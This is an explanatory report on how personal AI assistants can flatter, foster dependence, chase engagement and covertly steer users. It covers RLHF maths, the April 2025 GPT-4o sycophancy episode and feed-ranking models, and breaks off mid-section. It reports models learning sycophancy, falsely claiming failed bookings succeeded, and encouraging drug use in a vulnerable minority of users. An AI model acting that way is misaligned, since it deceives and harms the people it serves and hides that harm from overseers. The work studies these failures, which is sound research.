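# Persuasion, Dependence and Attention Harms from Personal AI Assistants

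## What are always-present assistants, and what does supposing a plateau mean?

A personal AI assistant is a general-purpose AI program that one person uses across daily life, for work, errands, health questions and private troubles. It usually has a memory of earlier conversations and access to some of that person's data. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best-known example. Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI are narrower products, meant mainly for friendship or romance with an AI character. But people confide in general-purpose assistants too. Those assistants also increasingly run in the background and send messages that the user did not request at that moment.

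Researchers call an AI system aligned when it does what the people it serves would want. Much of the writing on alignment concerns systems more capable than any human. A personal assistant can fail in more ordinary ways. It may flatter its user, encourage the user to depend on it, hold the user's attention for its maker's benefit, or nudge the user's beliefs without disclosing it. None of these failures obviously requires a highly capable model, so it is worth asking which of them would still matter if AI stopped becoming more capable.

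### The parts of an assistant

An always-present assistant is built around a language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to continue whatever text it receives. On its own, this program makes a poor adviser, because it may continue a question with another question. Post-training, a further round of training on example answers and on judgments of which replies are better, teaches it to respond helpfully. It also determines how readily the assistant agrees, how warm it sounds, and whether it ends by inviting another message. The assistant's behaviour therefore depends heavily on which replies are judged better.

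The developer also writes a system prompt, instructions that precede every conversation and that the user normally never sees. It can set a tone, forbid certain topics, or give the assistant a goal. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) built a companion named "Day" and had 22 adults chat with it for a month, about 75 hours in all. Day had a goal for each conversation and kept a profile of each user. The participants learned about the goals and profiles only in interviews afterwards.

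Memory carries facts about the user from one conversation to the next. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how this feature has changed in ChatGPT. In April 2024, ChatGPT stored a fact mostly when the user gave a strong cue, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July. A year later, OpenAI added a background process that reviews past chats and builds a profile of the user, including things mentioned only in passing. The 2026 version relies much more on that process and updates entries as time passes, so that "going to Singapore" becomes "went to Singapore". Users can view a summary of what the system has stored and correct it.

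Connecting other accounts gives an assistant personal data beyond what the user has typed. ChatGPT, for example, can draw on Gmail and Google Calendar. Both connections are off by default, but OpenAI says that once a user turns them on, ChatGPT can read from them in the background. Voice changes the setting of a conversation more than its content, because people can talk to an assistant while cooking or lying in bed, where few would type.

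The newest feature of these assistants is the unprompted message. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) announced a feature in which ChatGPT does research overnight, drawing on memory, past chats and the user's feedback, and presents a set of cards each morning. OpenAI designed each day's set to end, and the cards expire unless the user saves them or follows up on them. The company describes Pulse as "Meant to work for you, not to keep you scrolling", which is a statement of intent. On the same page, it invites users to rate the cards with a thumb up or down, which shapes what appears the next day. By August 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026), free users could have up to three active scheduled tasks, and Plus and Pro subscribers could have the assistant respond whenever a new email arrived.

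One of OpenAI's demonstrations shows how these parts combine. A user mentions a work trip to Singapore in July with a few free days at the end, and asks for a plan. The model supplies general knowledge of the city, and web searches add opening hours. Without memory, the model produces a tourist's itinerary, with the first dinner at a crowded hawker market (a hall of cheap food stalls) and a beach resort as one option for the last day. With memory, it suggests a bird park and a night safari because the user photographs wildlife. It moves the first dinner to a restaurant that takes reservations because the user dislikes cramped solo seating. It also advises against the beach resort and says any hotel must have strong air conditioning.

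Post-training shapes the manner of the reply, which gives a confident ranking "for you" when a plain list would have been enough. A system prompt could have influenced the choice of hotels without any sign of it in the reply. The assistant ends by asking for the exact dates, which it wouldn't need to do if it were connected to the user's calendar. With Pulse switched on, the user might not have had to ask at all, since OpenAI lists restaurant suggestions for an upcoming trip among its examples of what Pulse can deliver. If a smart speaker read the same advice aloud, the user would lose the links to sources and probably most of the alternatives.

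### Who uses them, and for what

About half of US adults use chatbots, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults conducted in February. Roughly a quarter use them daily. So far only 4% use them almost constantly, though that is some ten million people.

More adults use chatbots for advice than for companionship. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* reports that 20% of adults use them for medical advice, 10% for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship. Among adults under 30, one in five get emotional support from chatbots, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*. These percentages include anyone who ever uses a chatbot for the purpose, so someone who asks one question about a rash counts the same as someone who seeks medical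 advice every night.

Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) found that 27% of American adult internet users have significant emotional or social dealings with AI. The gap between this and Pew's 4% probably has more to do with Elon's broader question than with who was surveyed. For example, someone who talks to ChatGPT about a bad day may well not call it companionship.

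Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026) reported the results in November in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*. Of those surveyed, 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship, and in most countries they gave their AI companionship a middling rating. Daily use ranged from 20% in the United States, Canada and Britain to almost 40% in Brazil. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but a survey taken at one time cannot show whether the loneliness or the AI use came first.

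Companies are also designing hardware for constant presence. In July 2026 Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the project, that OpenAI's first consumer device with the designer Jony Ive would be a home speaker without a screen. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker*, lists its reported features. It has a camera and other sensors to read its surroundings, and a battery so that its owner can carry it from room to room. It uses emails to build a picture of its owner, and some of its parts move by themselves to make it seem alive. TechSpot's *OpenAI's mysterious ChatGPT device is a $300+ doughnut-shaped smart speaker* (2026) reports its shape and price, and Kanchwala, in *OpenAI's First Hardware Device By Jony Ive To Be A Screenless Speaker*, says it is expected to go on sale in 2027. The product is unreleased, so these details may change.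 About a third of American adults already own a smart speaker, but a speaker that draws on their email and is designed to seem alive would be new to them.

### The supposition

Supposing a capability plateau means assuming that models stop becoming more capable while their use, memory and access to data keep growing. This is not a forecast, and AI is still advancing fast as of December 2026.

Supposing a plateau is still useful because it helps separate the causes of different harms. Some worries about AI depend on what future systems will be able to do. Others depend on what users reward, what companies measure and how many hours a day the assistant is present, all of which would remain if abilities stopped improving. If a harm would persist under a plateau, waiting for models to improve, or to stop improving, will not fix it.

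Supposing a plateau means assuming only that the underlying model's skill stays fixed. Developers could still repeat post-training, so next year's assistant might be warmer or blunter than this year's without being any smarter. They could also sell more smart speakers and connect assistants to more inboxes. Memory is harder to classify. OpenAI describes its 2026 memory system as more capable than the previous one, and in an ordinary sense it is, but here the change counts as growth in what the assistant has stored about the user, which can continue during a plateau. Whether a plateau would ease or worsen these harms overall is a separate question, since protective measures might stall too.

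### Four failures

An invented example helps distinguish the failures. A retired man is writing a novel and shows his assistant the new pages every morning.

Sycophancy is unwarranted agreement, flattery or validation, as when the assistant calls a flat chapter gripping. Praising a chapter that really is gripping is not sycophancy. In social sycophancy, the assistant gives unwarranted affirmation to the user's actions, perspective or self-image rather than to a factual claim. For example, it might assure him that he is right to stop speaking to the daughter who disliked chapter three.

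Cultivated reliance is behaviour by an assistant that fosters emotional dependence. A person is emotionally dependent if they need the assistant for comfort and either become distressed when it is absent or neglect other sources of support. The man might become dependent without encouragement, because he is lonely and the assistant is there. The assistant fails when its replies encourage that dependence, for instance by telling him how much it looks forward to their mornings.

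Engagement optimisation means training or selecting a system because it increases measured use, such as time spent, messages sent or return visits. Unlike the other failures, it is something a company does, and no one can identify it from a single reply. If the developer compares two versions of the assistant and releases one because it brings the novelist back on more mornings, the developer has optimised for engagement, even if every sentence he reads is true. Engagement optimisation can also cause the flattery and the reliance.

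Covert steering is influence on a user's beliefs or choices when the user does not know its aim or source. For example, an assistant recommends a self-publishing service that pays the assistant's developer for referrals, and the user never learns of the payment. Even if the service suits the user, they would have weighed the advice differently had they known.

The four overlap. A single warm compliment could be undeserved, deepen his attachment and exist because of a company's figures for return visits. They need separate names because they require different evidence. Transcripts can show flattery, but only the developer's records or an experiment can show why a version was released.

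### When influence is a failure

Advice is useless if it changes nothing. The traveller to Singapore asked for help choosing where to eat, and will eat somewhere different because of the reply. Influence is a failure when it works against the user, or when it works in a way the user would reject if they knew about it.

Disclosure is a rough way to check the route, and Yun and colleagues came close to trying it. When they revealed Day's goals, strategies and user profiles, some participants felt empowered, while others felt disenchanted, as if they had seen the puppet strings. The study had only 22 participants, so it can't show how common either response is. But the results suggest that one user can accept a hidden design that another objects to, which makes it hard for a developer to decide for all users at once whether a design is acceptable.

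Whether an assistant is working against a user can be judged by at least three standards: what users choose now, what they endorse on reflection, and what leaves them better off. These often agree, but in the novelist's case they can conflict. Judged by his present choices, the assistant should praise his pages, since he gives praise a thumbs-up and comes back for more. When he reflects calmly, though, he insists that he wants an honest reader and would rather know if no publisher will take the book, which calls for a frank verdict. Now suppose that writing is his reason for getting up in the morning, and that a frank verdict would make him give it up and leave him unhappier for years. If the aim is to leave him better off, the assistant should perhaps keep quiet about publishers and steer him towards a local writing group.

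Present choice is easier to measure than reflection or welfare, but for this subject it is the least trustworthy of the three. Clicks and return visits are good evidence of what people want from a kettle, but an assistant that talks to its users all day may shape the preferences that their clicks express. Reflection is better evidence because users step back from the conversation to judge it, although people describe themselves as braver than they are, and a year of daily flattery could bias that judgment too. On many moral views, welfare is what ultimately matters, but it is the hardest to measure and gives whoever measures it the most licence to interfere.

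Measures in use tend to mix these or leave some out. OpenAI judges its memory system by whether it carries useful context forward, follows the user's preferences and stays current. An assistant could do well on all three and still routinely flatter its user. Yun and colleagues would ask whether an interaction leaves the person with "more clarity, choice, and confidence". Clarity and confidence can conflict, because undeserved praise raises the novelist's confidence by reducing his clarity.

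The obvious objection is that this is paternalistic. An adult who wants encouragement from a machine is entitled to it, just as he is entitled to a sentimental film or a flattering barber. A company that withholds it because it thinks that is better for him overrides his judgment about his own life, and it does this to millions of people it has never met. There is also little reason to think that software companies are wise about how to live.

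This objection has force against the welfare standard but much less against reflection, because asking the novelist what kind of reader he wants, and then holding the assistant to his answer, defers to him. Developers cannot avoid the choice, since post-training has to aim at something. A company that trains on thumbs-up ratings has already put what a user wants when he is most eager for praise above what he wants when he is calm. The objection does show that if an informed adult has thought about it and still prefers comfort to candour, the assistant may comfort him, provided it does not lie to him about what it is doing. Evidence that he is worse off is then a reason to raise the question with him again, not to overrule him in secret. Welfare deserves more weight for a fifteen-year-old, the youngest age in Gallup's sample, as it does in most decisions adults make for children.

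So reflective endorsement is the most defensible main standard, with welfare as a check on it and what a person chooses now as weak evidence of either. By that standard, the novelist should get his honest reader.

### Three tests

Whether a failure would outlast progress in AI is a separate question from whether it is a failure at all. Three tests address it.

1. Does the failure occur with existing models?
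2. Would its cause survive a plateau?
3. Does exposure to it grow with use alone?

The first test excludes harms that depend on abilities no model yet has. If capabilities plateau, no future system will be able to talk anybody into anything, though it may be reasonable to fear one. To pass, a failure needs evidence from models people have already used, preferably from ordinary use as well as from experiments designed to provoke the failure.

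The second test is the most demanding, because many present faults would disappear without any gain in ability. A cause survives a plateau when the people who could remove it either cannot see it or gain from leaving it in place. In an example from OpenAI, a user at home in California asked for takeaway food that was still open that night, and the assistant, relying on an outdated memory, suggested all-night restaurants in Singapore. Nobody benefits from such an error and the user notices it at once, so the company has the motive and the information to fix it, and OpenAI reports that its newer memory system does. With undeserved praise, the user may not notice the fault and may reward it, and the company may interpret the result as satisfaction.

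A failure passes the third test if any of three kinds of growth in exposure would increase the harm it causes while the model stayed the same. More people could use assistants, each user could spend more hours with one, or the file on each user could get longer. Adoption surveys measure only the first. A rise in the number of conversations is not enough if users learn to recognise the failure as quickly as they encounter it.

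## How does training on approval and return visits produce flattery and manipulation?

Whether undeserved praise would persist through a plateau depends on what causes it. The best-studied cause is developers' use of people's ratings in post-training. Companies also test finished versions on users and may prefer the one that brings more people back. Both practices can make an assistant more flattering even if nobody at the company wants that, because ratings and return visits depend on how a reply felt as well as how good it was.

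### From a rating to a changed model

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure for training an assistant on people's preferences. A developer first trains the assistant on examples of good answers. The assistant then writes pairs of replies to the same prompts, and people choose the reply they prefer from each pair. The developer uses these choices to train a reward model, which scores any reply. The gap between two scores predicts how often people will choose one reply over the other. In the most common version, the Bradley-Terry model, equal scores predict an even split, and a reply that scores 0.5 higher should be chosen about 62% of the time. Finally, the assistant writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

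Without a brake, that last step would push the assistant towards whatever odd text the reward model happened to score highest. Developers therefore charge for drift. Training maximises

average reward − β × (distance from the original model)

where the distance is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. β (beta) is the price of drifting. A high β keeps the assistant close to the original model, and a low β lets the reward model pull it a long way. A model's policy is the set of probabilities with which it gives each possible reply, and the policy that maximises this quantity has an exact form:

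new probability of a reply ∝ original probability × exp(reward / β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Each reply's original probability is multiplied by the exponential term, and the results are rescaled so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the novelist's assistant responds to a flat chapter by calling it gripping half the time and saying that the middle drags the other half. The reward model scores the praise 0.5 higher, and β is 0.25. Training then raises the odds of praise from even to exp(0.5 / 0.25) = exp(2), or about 7.4 to 1, so the assistant praises the chapter 88% of the time.

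If there are only two possible replies and p is the chance of praise, the extra reward is 0.5p and the penalty is β × [p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)], plus a constant. The reward minus the penalty is highest where 0.5 = β ln(p / (1 − p)), so the odds of praise are exp(0.5 / β).

A score gap of 0.5 means that raters preferred the praise about 62 times in 100, yet the assistant now gives it 88 times in 100. With a β of 1 it would have matched the raters, and with a β of 0.1 it would praise the chapter 99% of the time. So an assistant can flatter users far more consistently than raters preferred flattery. If it had praised the chapter only 1% of the time before training, that would rise to only 7%. But if the developer repeats the training, starting each round from the previous round's model, the 7% becomes 36% and then 80%.

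Real training only approximates the formula, but small rewards still change a model's replies quickly. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) reports an experiment that added a bonus of half a standard deviation to the reward of any reply containing the word "absolutely". Within 100 training steps, the models were earning the bonus on nearly every reply. Rafailov and colleagues mainly propose a shortcut that trains on the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model. This method aims at the same solution, so it doesn't remove the effect of a bias in the ratings. Switching to thumbs-up data doesn't remove it either, since a developer can train a model to predict the thumbs-up and use the prediction as the reward.

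### How much do ratings favour agreement?

The formula amplifies flattery only if flattering replies score higher. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, found early evidence that they often do. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The assistants gave warmer feedback on a poem or an argument if the user claimed to have written it. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when the user doubted its answer and asked whether it was sure.

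To look for a cause of sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's preference data for 23 features. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which reply people had chosen. But no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen. When they optimised replies against the reward model used to train Claude 2, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

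The formula predicts mixed results like these. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that when a user has a false belief, light optimisation increases agreement with it if agreeing replies get a higher average reward than correcting ones, and reduces agreement if they get a lower one. They then wrote prompts containing a user's mistake, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on roughly 30–40% of prompts. As they selected the best-scoring reply from larger sets, the model became more sycophantic on those prompts and more truthful on the rest. After full training against a reward model, the model agreed with users' mistakes more often overall than before.

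Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the reply, because that person may hold the mistaken belief the prompt expresses. They did not test this, but anyone who presses a thumbs-up button in a chat app is judging a reply to their own prompt.

*From Preference Data to Personalization*, by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026), argues that the usual account of how ratings produce flattery is too simple. It separates warranted from unwarranted agreement in three large sets of human choices. People preferred the more agreeable reply by only 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena (a site where users vote on rival models) and 1.5 in Community Alignment (collected from people in five countries). Ties were the most common outcome in all three. The preference was often strongest where the user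 was right, which means much of it came from people rewarding correct answers.

Training can amplify even a weak preference for agreeable replies. Leaving ties aside, people chose the more agreeable reply 59% of the time in Anthropic's data and 52% in Community Alignment. If nothing else affected the score, training with a β of 0.25 would raise these to about 80% and 60%. The averages also hide some worrying cases. When the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters slightly penalised it. That gap fits the conjecture about people who judge answers to their own questions, though the two datasets differ in other ways as well. It also suggests that developers can remove much of the bias by choosing raters and instructions carefully.

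Replacing human raters with an AI judge does not reliably prevent sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a Claude model to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. Some of the instructions rewarded replies that validated the user's views. A small model trained on such instructions agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test prompts, compared with 36.9% for models trained on instructions that stressed the opposite values. The effect is modest, and the researchers had picked 20 values that seemed likely to produce it. When they chose 20 values at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

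Sycophancy also has sources other than ratings. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) used multiple-choice questions to test 13 versions of small open models at successive stages of training. Models that had only learned from text already shifted their answers towards a claim in the prompt, and shifted further when the claim was attributed to a professor than to an unreliable source. The tendency to drop a correct answer when the user objected was largely absent before post-training but present in every version after it, including versions that had seen example answers but no ratings. Since example answers often come from earlier assistants, newer models may learn the habit from them.

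### From flattery to manipulation

An assistant trained on its own users' approval can learn worse behavior than agreeing with them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down signals from users simulated by other language models. Some users wanted support for a harmful urge, such as taking drugs. Others wanted a ticket booked, asked whether to try something risky, or raised political questions.

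The main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which was small even for 2024 and had gone through safety training. At first it almost always behaved well. Within a few rounds of training, it was encouraging drug use and violence in users who rewarded encouragement. In the booking scenario, the tool always failed, and users gave poor ratings when the assistant admitted this. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip.

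In those runs every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for conversations that resemble therapy. The researchers therefore made most users sensible and left a minority "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. A short background text hinted at which kind of user the model was talking to. Even when only 2% were gameable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else proper advice. It learned to treat the two groups differently because doing so earned the most reward. The result held when the hints did not mention gullibility.

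An average score can almost completely hide harm to a small group of users. Suppose 98 of every 100 users rate an assistant at 70 out of 100 both before and after training, while the other two go from 40 to 90 because it now tells them what they want to hear. Average satisfaction rises from 69.4 to 70.4, and the company sees a slightly better product. Direct checks for harm can miss the problem too. If the assistant misbehaves only with the vulnerable 2%, a reviewer who reads conversations with 100 random users has a 13% chance of finding nothing wrong. Standard benchmarks are even less reliable, because their prompts may contain no sign that a user is vulnerable. On public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the model that targeted 2% of users scored the same as before its training. Mixing safety examples into the training improved other models' scores but did little to reduce the harm.

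The experiment shows that this kind of manipulation does not require a very capable model. It is weaker evidence of how often the problem arises in practice, because the users were artificial and the researchers chose what to reward. Williams and colleagues repeated the basic result on Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, which also date from 2024. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the 2% result with real users, which would be expensive and ethically hard to justify. The closest human evidence Williams and colleagues cite is a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human judgments taught models to mislead their human judges about whether answers were correct.

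### What happened when companies trained on real reactions

Companies have run milder versions of the experiment on live products. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training a model to earn more "Love" reactions and then comparing three variants, each on at least a million real prompts. Training moderately on this signal raised the rate of "Love" reactions by 9.7%, and training aggressively on it raised the rate by 28%. The aggressively trained variant also began ending conversations for no good reason.

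*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes improving an engaging chat model over many releases, suggests why training on approval produces flattery. The developers found that users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when they are saying thanks and good night. A model trained to predict thumbs-ups therefore learns to score farewells and flattery highly. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to a clarifying question, which favoured long replies over asking what the user meant.

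The same developers supply some of the best evidence that ratings carry real information. In a small study, predicted thumbs-up and predicted willingness to continue chatting ranked model versions much as their main reward model did, and both rose across successive releases. Yet after a failed experiment, the developers judged these signals unfit for direct training and kept them only as extra scores for ranking candidate replies. Thumbs-up ratings can be a fair measure of quality when a model hasn't been trained to earn them, but once it has, the easiest gains come from replies that users like for reasons other than quality.

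Familiar distortions appear in these products when real people use them. Neither study tested whether harm was concentrated in a vulnerable minority, so the evidence for the 2% result still comes only from simulation.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, which OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was behaving badly, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people and also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

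The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

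A hypothetical example shows how a modest change in weights could do this. Suppose the main signal scores an agreeable reply 0.5 lower than a frank one, and the thumbs signal scores it 1.5 higher. If the thumbs signal has 20% of the weight, the agreeable reply scores 0.1 lower overall. At 30%, it scores 0.1 higher. With a β of 0.25 and two replies that were equally likely before training, this change in weight alone would raise the share of agreeable replies from 40% to 60%.

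OpenAI's checks before launch mostly looked good. In an A/B test, which gives different versions to different groups of users, the people who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off. The company had no launch test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh those impressions against the favourable results, and it decided to launch. It has since called this the wrong decision. It describes its explanation of the cause as only an early assessment, and gives no figures for the weights or the test results.

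### Return visits and the "HH" version

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously. Four employees said that one candidate for the April update, which staff called HH, stood out in A/B testing because users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back daily. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said the team had found HH off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language.

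The two accounts differ on one point. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told the Times that the tone team had set up a channel on Slack, the workplace chat service, to discuss sycophancy. Both statements could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests, but the warning sounds much clearer in the employees' version.

OpenAI publicly defends tracking return visits. Its spokesperson Hannah Wong said that people coming back shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, said that OpenAI hired an audience-measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT, and that this was controversial among staff at the time. OpenAI also says its A/B tests examine usage patterns. The reporters say, based on their interviews, that return visits helped decide the launch of HH, but OpenAI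 has not confirmed this. Neither the reporters' account nor OpenAI's shows that OpenAI trained the model to increase return visits.

Choosing between finished versions of an assistant shapes its behavior less than training does, because there are only a handful to choose from. It still works the same way as picking the best-scoring of several replies. If some versions are more flattering than others, and flattery brings people back, developers who choose by return visits will tend to pick the flattering ones. Social media companies have long ranked posts by comparable measures of engagement.

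A version can also win such tests without answering any question better. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) argues that a model can raise its score by steering users towards requests it handles well, for example by ending a response with an offer of an easy follow-up task. That argument is theoretical, but training on approval may produce similar endings on its own. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* reports that engagement bait became more common as its models were trained with an ordinary reward model, which had no data on return visits.

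OpenAI replaced HH with GG, an earlier version from late March. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries these included GG. They report that OpenAI did not want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding. Vocal users had mocked HH, which OpenAI withdrew within days, but the milder GG became the default again for hundreds of millions of people.

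OpenAI later released GPT-5, which was less validating, but the commercial pressure continued. In October 2025, according to four employees, Turley told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users and linked to a memo whose goals included a 5% increase in daily active users by the end of the year.

### When training can change what users want

OpenAI said in its first statement about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This is a natural fix, because a novelist who is pleased today by praise for a flat chapter will be disappointed when publishers reject the book. But over a longer period, an assistant can also raise satisfaction by changing what satisfies the user.

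Standard training methods treat a person's preferences as fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a theory in which preferences can change, including because of the system's own actions. In one example, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction may do better by soothing her worries about her health than by holding her to the plan. She would then eat badly and be sincerely content, an outcome that would have horrified her at the start.

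In a second example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories that would turn him into a believer. Before converting, Bob rates this at −100. Afterward, he rates each further dose at +100. If leaving him alone scores zero, a system that plans one step ahead leaves him alone, and over two steps conversion breaks even. Over three steps conversion scores −100 + 100 + 100 = +100, and each extra step adds another 100. The system does not need a goal of deceiving Bob to do this, because it is only maximizing the sum of the ratings he gives at each moment. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for simple cases in which a person can change once and cannot change back. If the changed person can be more satisfied on average in the long run, a system that plans far enough ahead will always score highest by causing the change.

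Planning over a shorter period removes some of these incentives but creates others. Clickbait pleases people now but loses their trust later, so only a system that plans ahead has an incentive to avoid it. Holding the system to the user's original preferences can keep those preferences from changing. A therapy chatbot trained on what a troubled man endorses in his first week may keep encouraging unhealthy thoughts that he would otherwise have outgrown. Ordinary training on ratings is closest to judging a reply by the person's state of mind after reading it, so it rewards anything that sways the rater, including flattering them, sounding authoritative or leaving out bad news.

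Good teachers also change what people want. If Bob had come to love opera instead of conspiracy theories, the same numbers would count as a success. Carroll and colleagues accept this and conclude that we cannot distinguish education from manipulation by the mathematics alone. They compare eight possible objectives and find faults in all of them. The most cautious objective allows influence only if every version of the person would prefer the result to having no assistant, and in Bob's case the only policy that meets this condition is to do nothing.

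Deliberate influence by assistants over months is still a theoretical worry. Williams and colleagues tried training on conversations of up to ten turns, but it was too unstable to produce more harm than training on one or two turns. An assistant with a long memory and daily contact would have more opportunity to influence its user, and both memory and contact could keep growing during a plateau. If an assistant did influence the novelist this way, what he said at the start would be better evidence of what he wants than what he says after a year of flattery, although he must also be free to change his mind.

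## What have social media feeds shown about holding attention?

Social media companies have been selecting for engagement for longer than the makers of assistants have, and on more people. Feeds are also easier for outsiders to study, because a browser extension can reorder what a volunteer sees without the company's help. The software that ranks a feed cannot hold a conversation or plan a trip, so any harm it does requires very little of the ability that would stop growing if AI progress plateaued.

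### How a feed decides what comes next

A recommender system chooses which items to show a user, and in what order, by using records of past behaviour to predict what the user will do with each item. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, describe two examples. In April 2023 Twitter (now X) predicted ten kinds of engagement with each tweet, including reposting, replying and lingering for at least two minutes. TikTok reportedly predicted how long a user would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment.

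The system then combines its predictions into one score for ranking each post, commonly by multiplying each predicted probability by a weight and adding the results. Suppose a like counts for 1 and a reply for 10. A holiday photograph with a 20% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reply scores 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25. A post sneering at the other political party, with a 10% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply, scores 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30. The sneering post ranks above the photograph, though it is half as likely to get a like, because replies carry more weight. The company may have set that weight high because replies look like conversation.

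Ranking of this kind relies on the assumption that people's choices show what they want, which economists call revealed preference. That assumption fails for feeds in a fairly specific way.

### Scrolling on when you would rather stop

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses a mathematical model to show that a platform that wants its users to be happy can still make them worse off, because it sees only what they do. Similarly, a party host who sees an empty bowl of crisps may conclude that the guests want more, when they may have been hoping someone would take the bowl away.

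Kleinberg and colleagues model a user with an impulsive side and a reflective side. After each item, there is a probability p, which they call the content's "moreishness", that the impulsive side is hooked and the user moves straight on to the next item. Otherwise, the reflective side decides whether to stay.

A simplified example shows how a feed can get more views and still be worse for its users. Each item in feed A is worth 1 to the user on reflection, and the probability that the user views another item after it is 0.5. Each item in feed B is worth 0.4, and the probability of another view is 0.9. Each view also takes time that would have been worth 0.5 to the user if spent on something else. If p is the probability of another view, the expected number of views is 1 / (1 − p), so feed A gets 2 and feed B gets 10. The net value of A is 2 × (1 − 0.5) = +1, and that of B is 10 × (0.4 − 0.5)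 = −1. A company that compared the feeds by views would pick B, which holds people five times as long and leaves them worse off than if they had never opened it.

The full model adds that appetite runs out. After each item the considered side still wants more with probability q, and once it is satisfied, further items are worth nothing to it. If v is the average value of an item and W is the value of the time it takes, then

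expected views = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

expected net value = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

In each line, the first term covers the part of the session the user wanted and the second covers the overrun. The considered side also decides whether to open the app at all, and in the model it stays away if the net value would be negative. With v = 1, W = 0.5 and q = 0.5, making the content more moreish has these effects:

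| Moreishness (p) | Expected views | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 0.67 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0 (5 if the user came) | 0 (−0.5 if the user came) |

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only a feed's moreishness (its appeal to impulse) varies, sessions are longest exactly where a visit is worth nothing to the user. A company that kept increasing moreishness would see sessions lengthen steadily until its users abruptly quit. The paper doesn't conclude that engagement is always a bad guide, because if content that appeals to impulse is also better content, users gain from some of it and the losses begin only past a certain point.

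A company cannot tell from session length alone whether people stay because they value the content or on impulse, but other measurements help. If sessions lengthen while fewer people visit, the content is probably moreish. If many users leave as soon as the app suggests a break, they were probably staying on impulse. The return visits that OpenAI tracked are better evidence of value than minutes spent, because a person's considered side decides whether to come back. This holds only if people foresee how long they will stay and nothing prompts them to return.

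### How much use is overrun?

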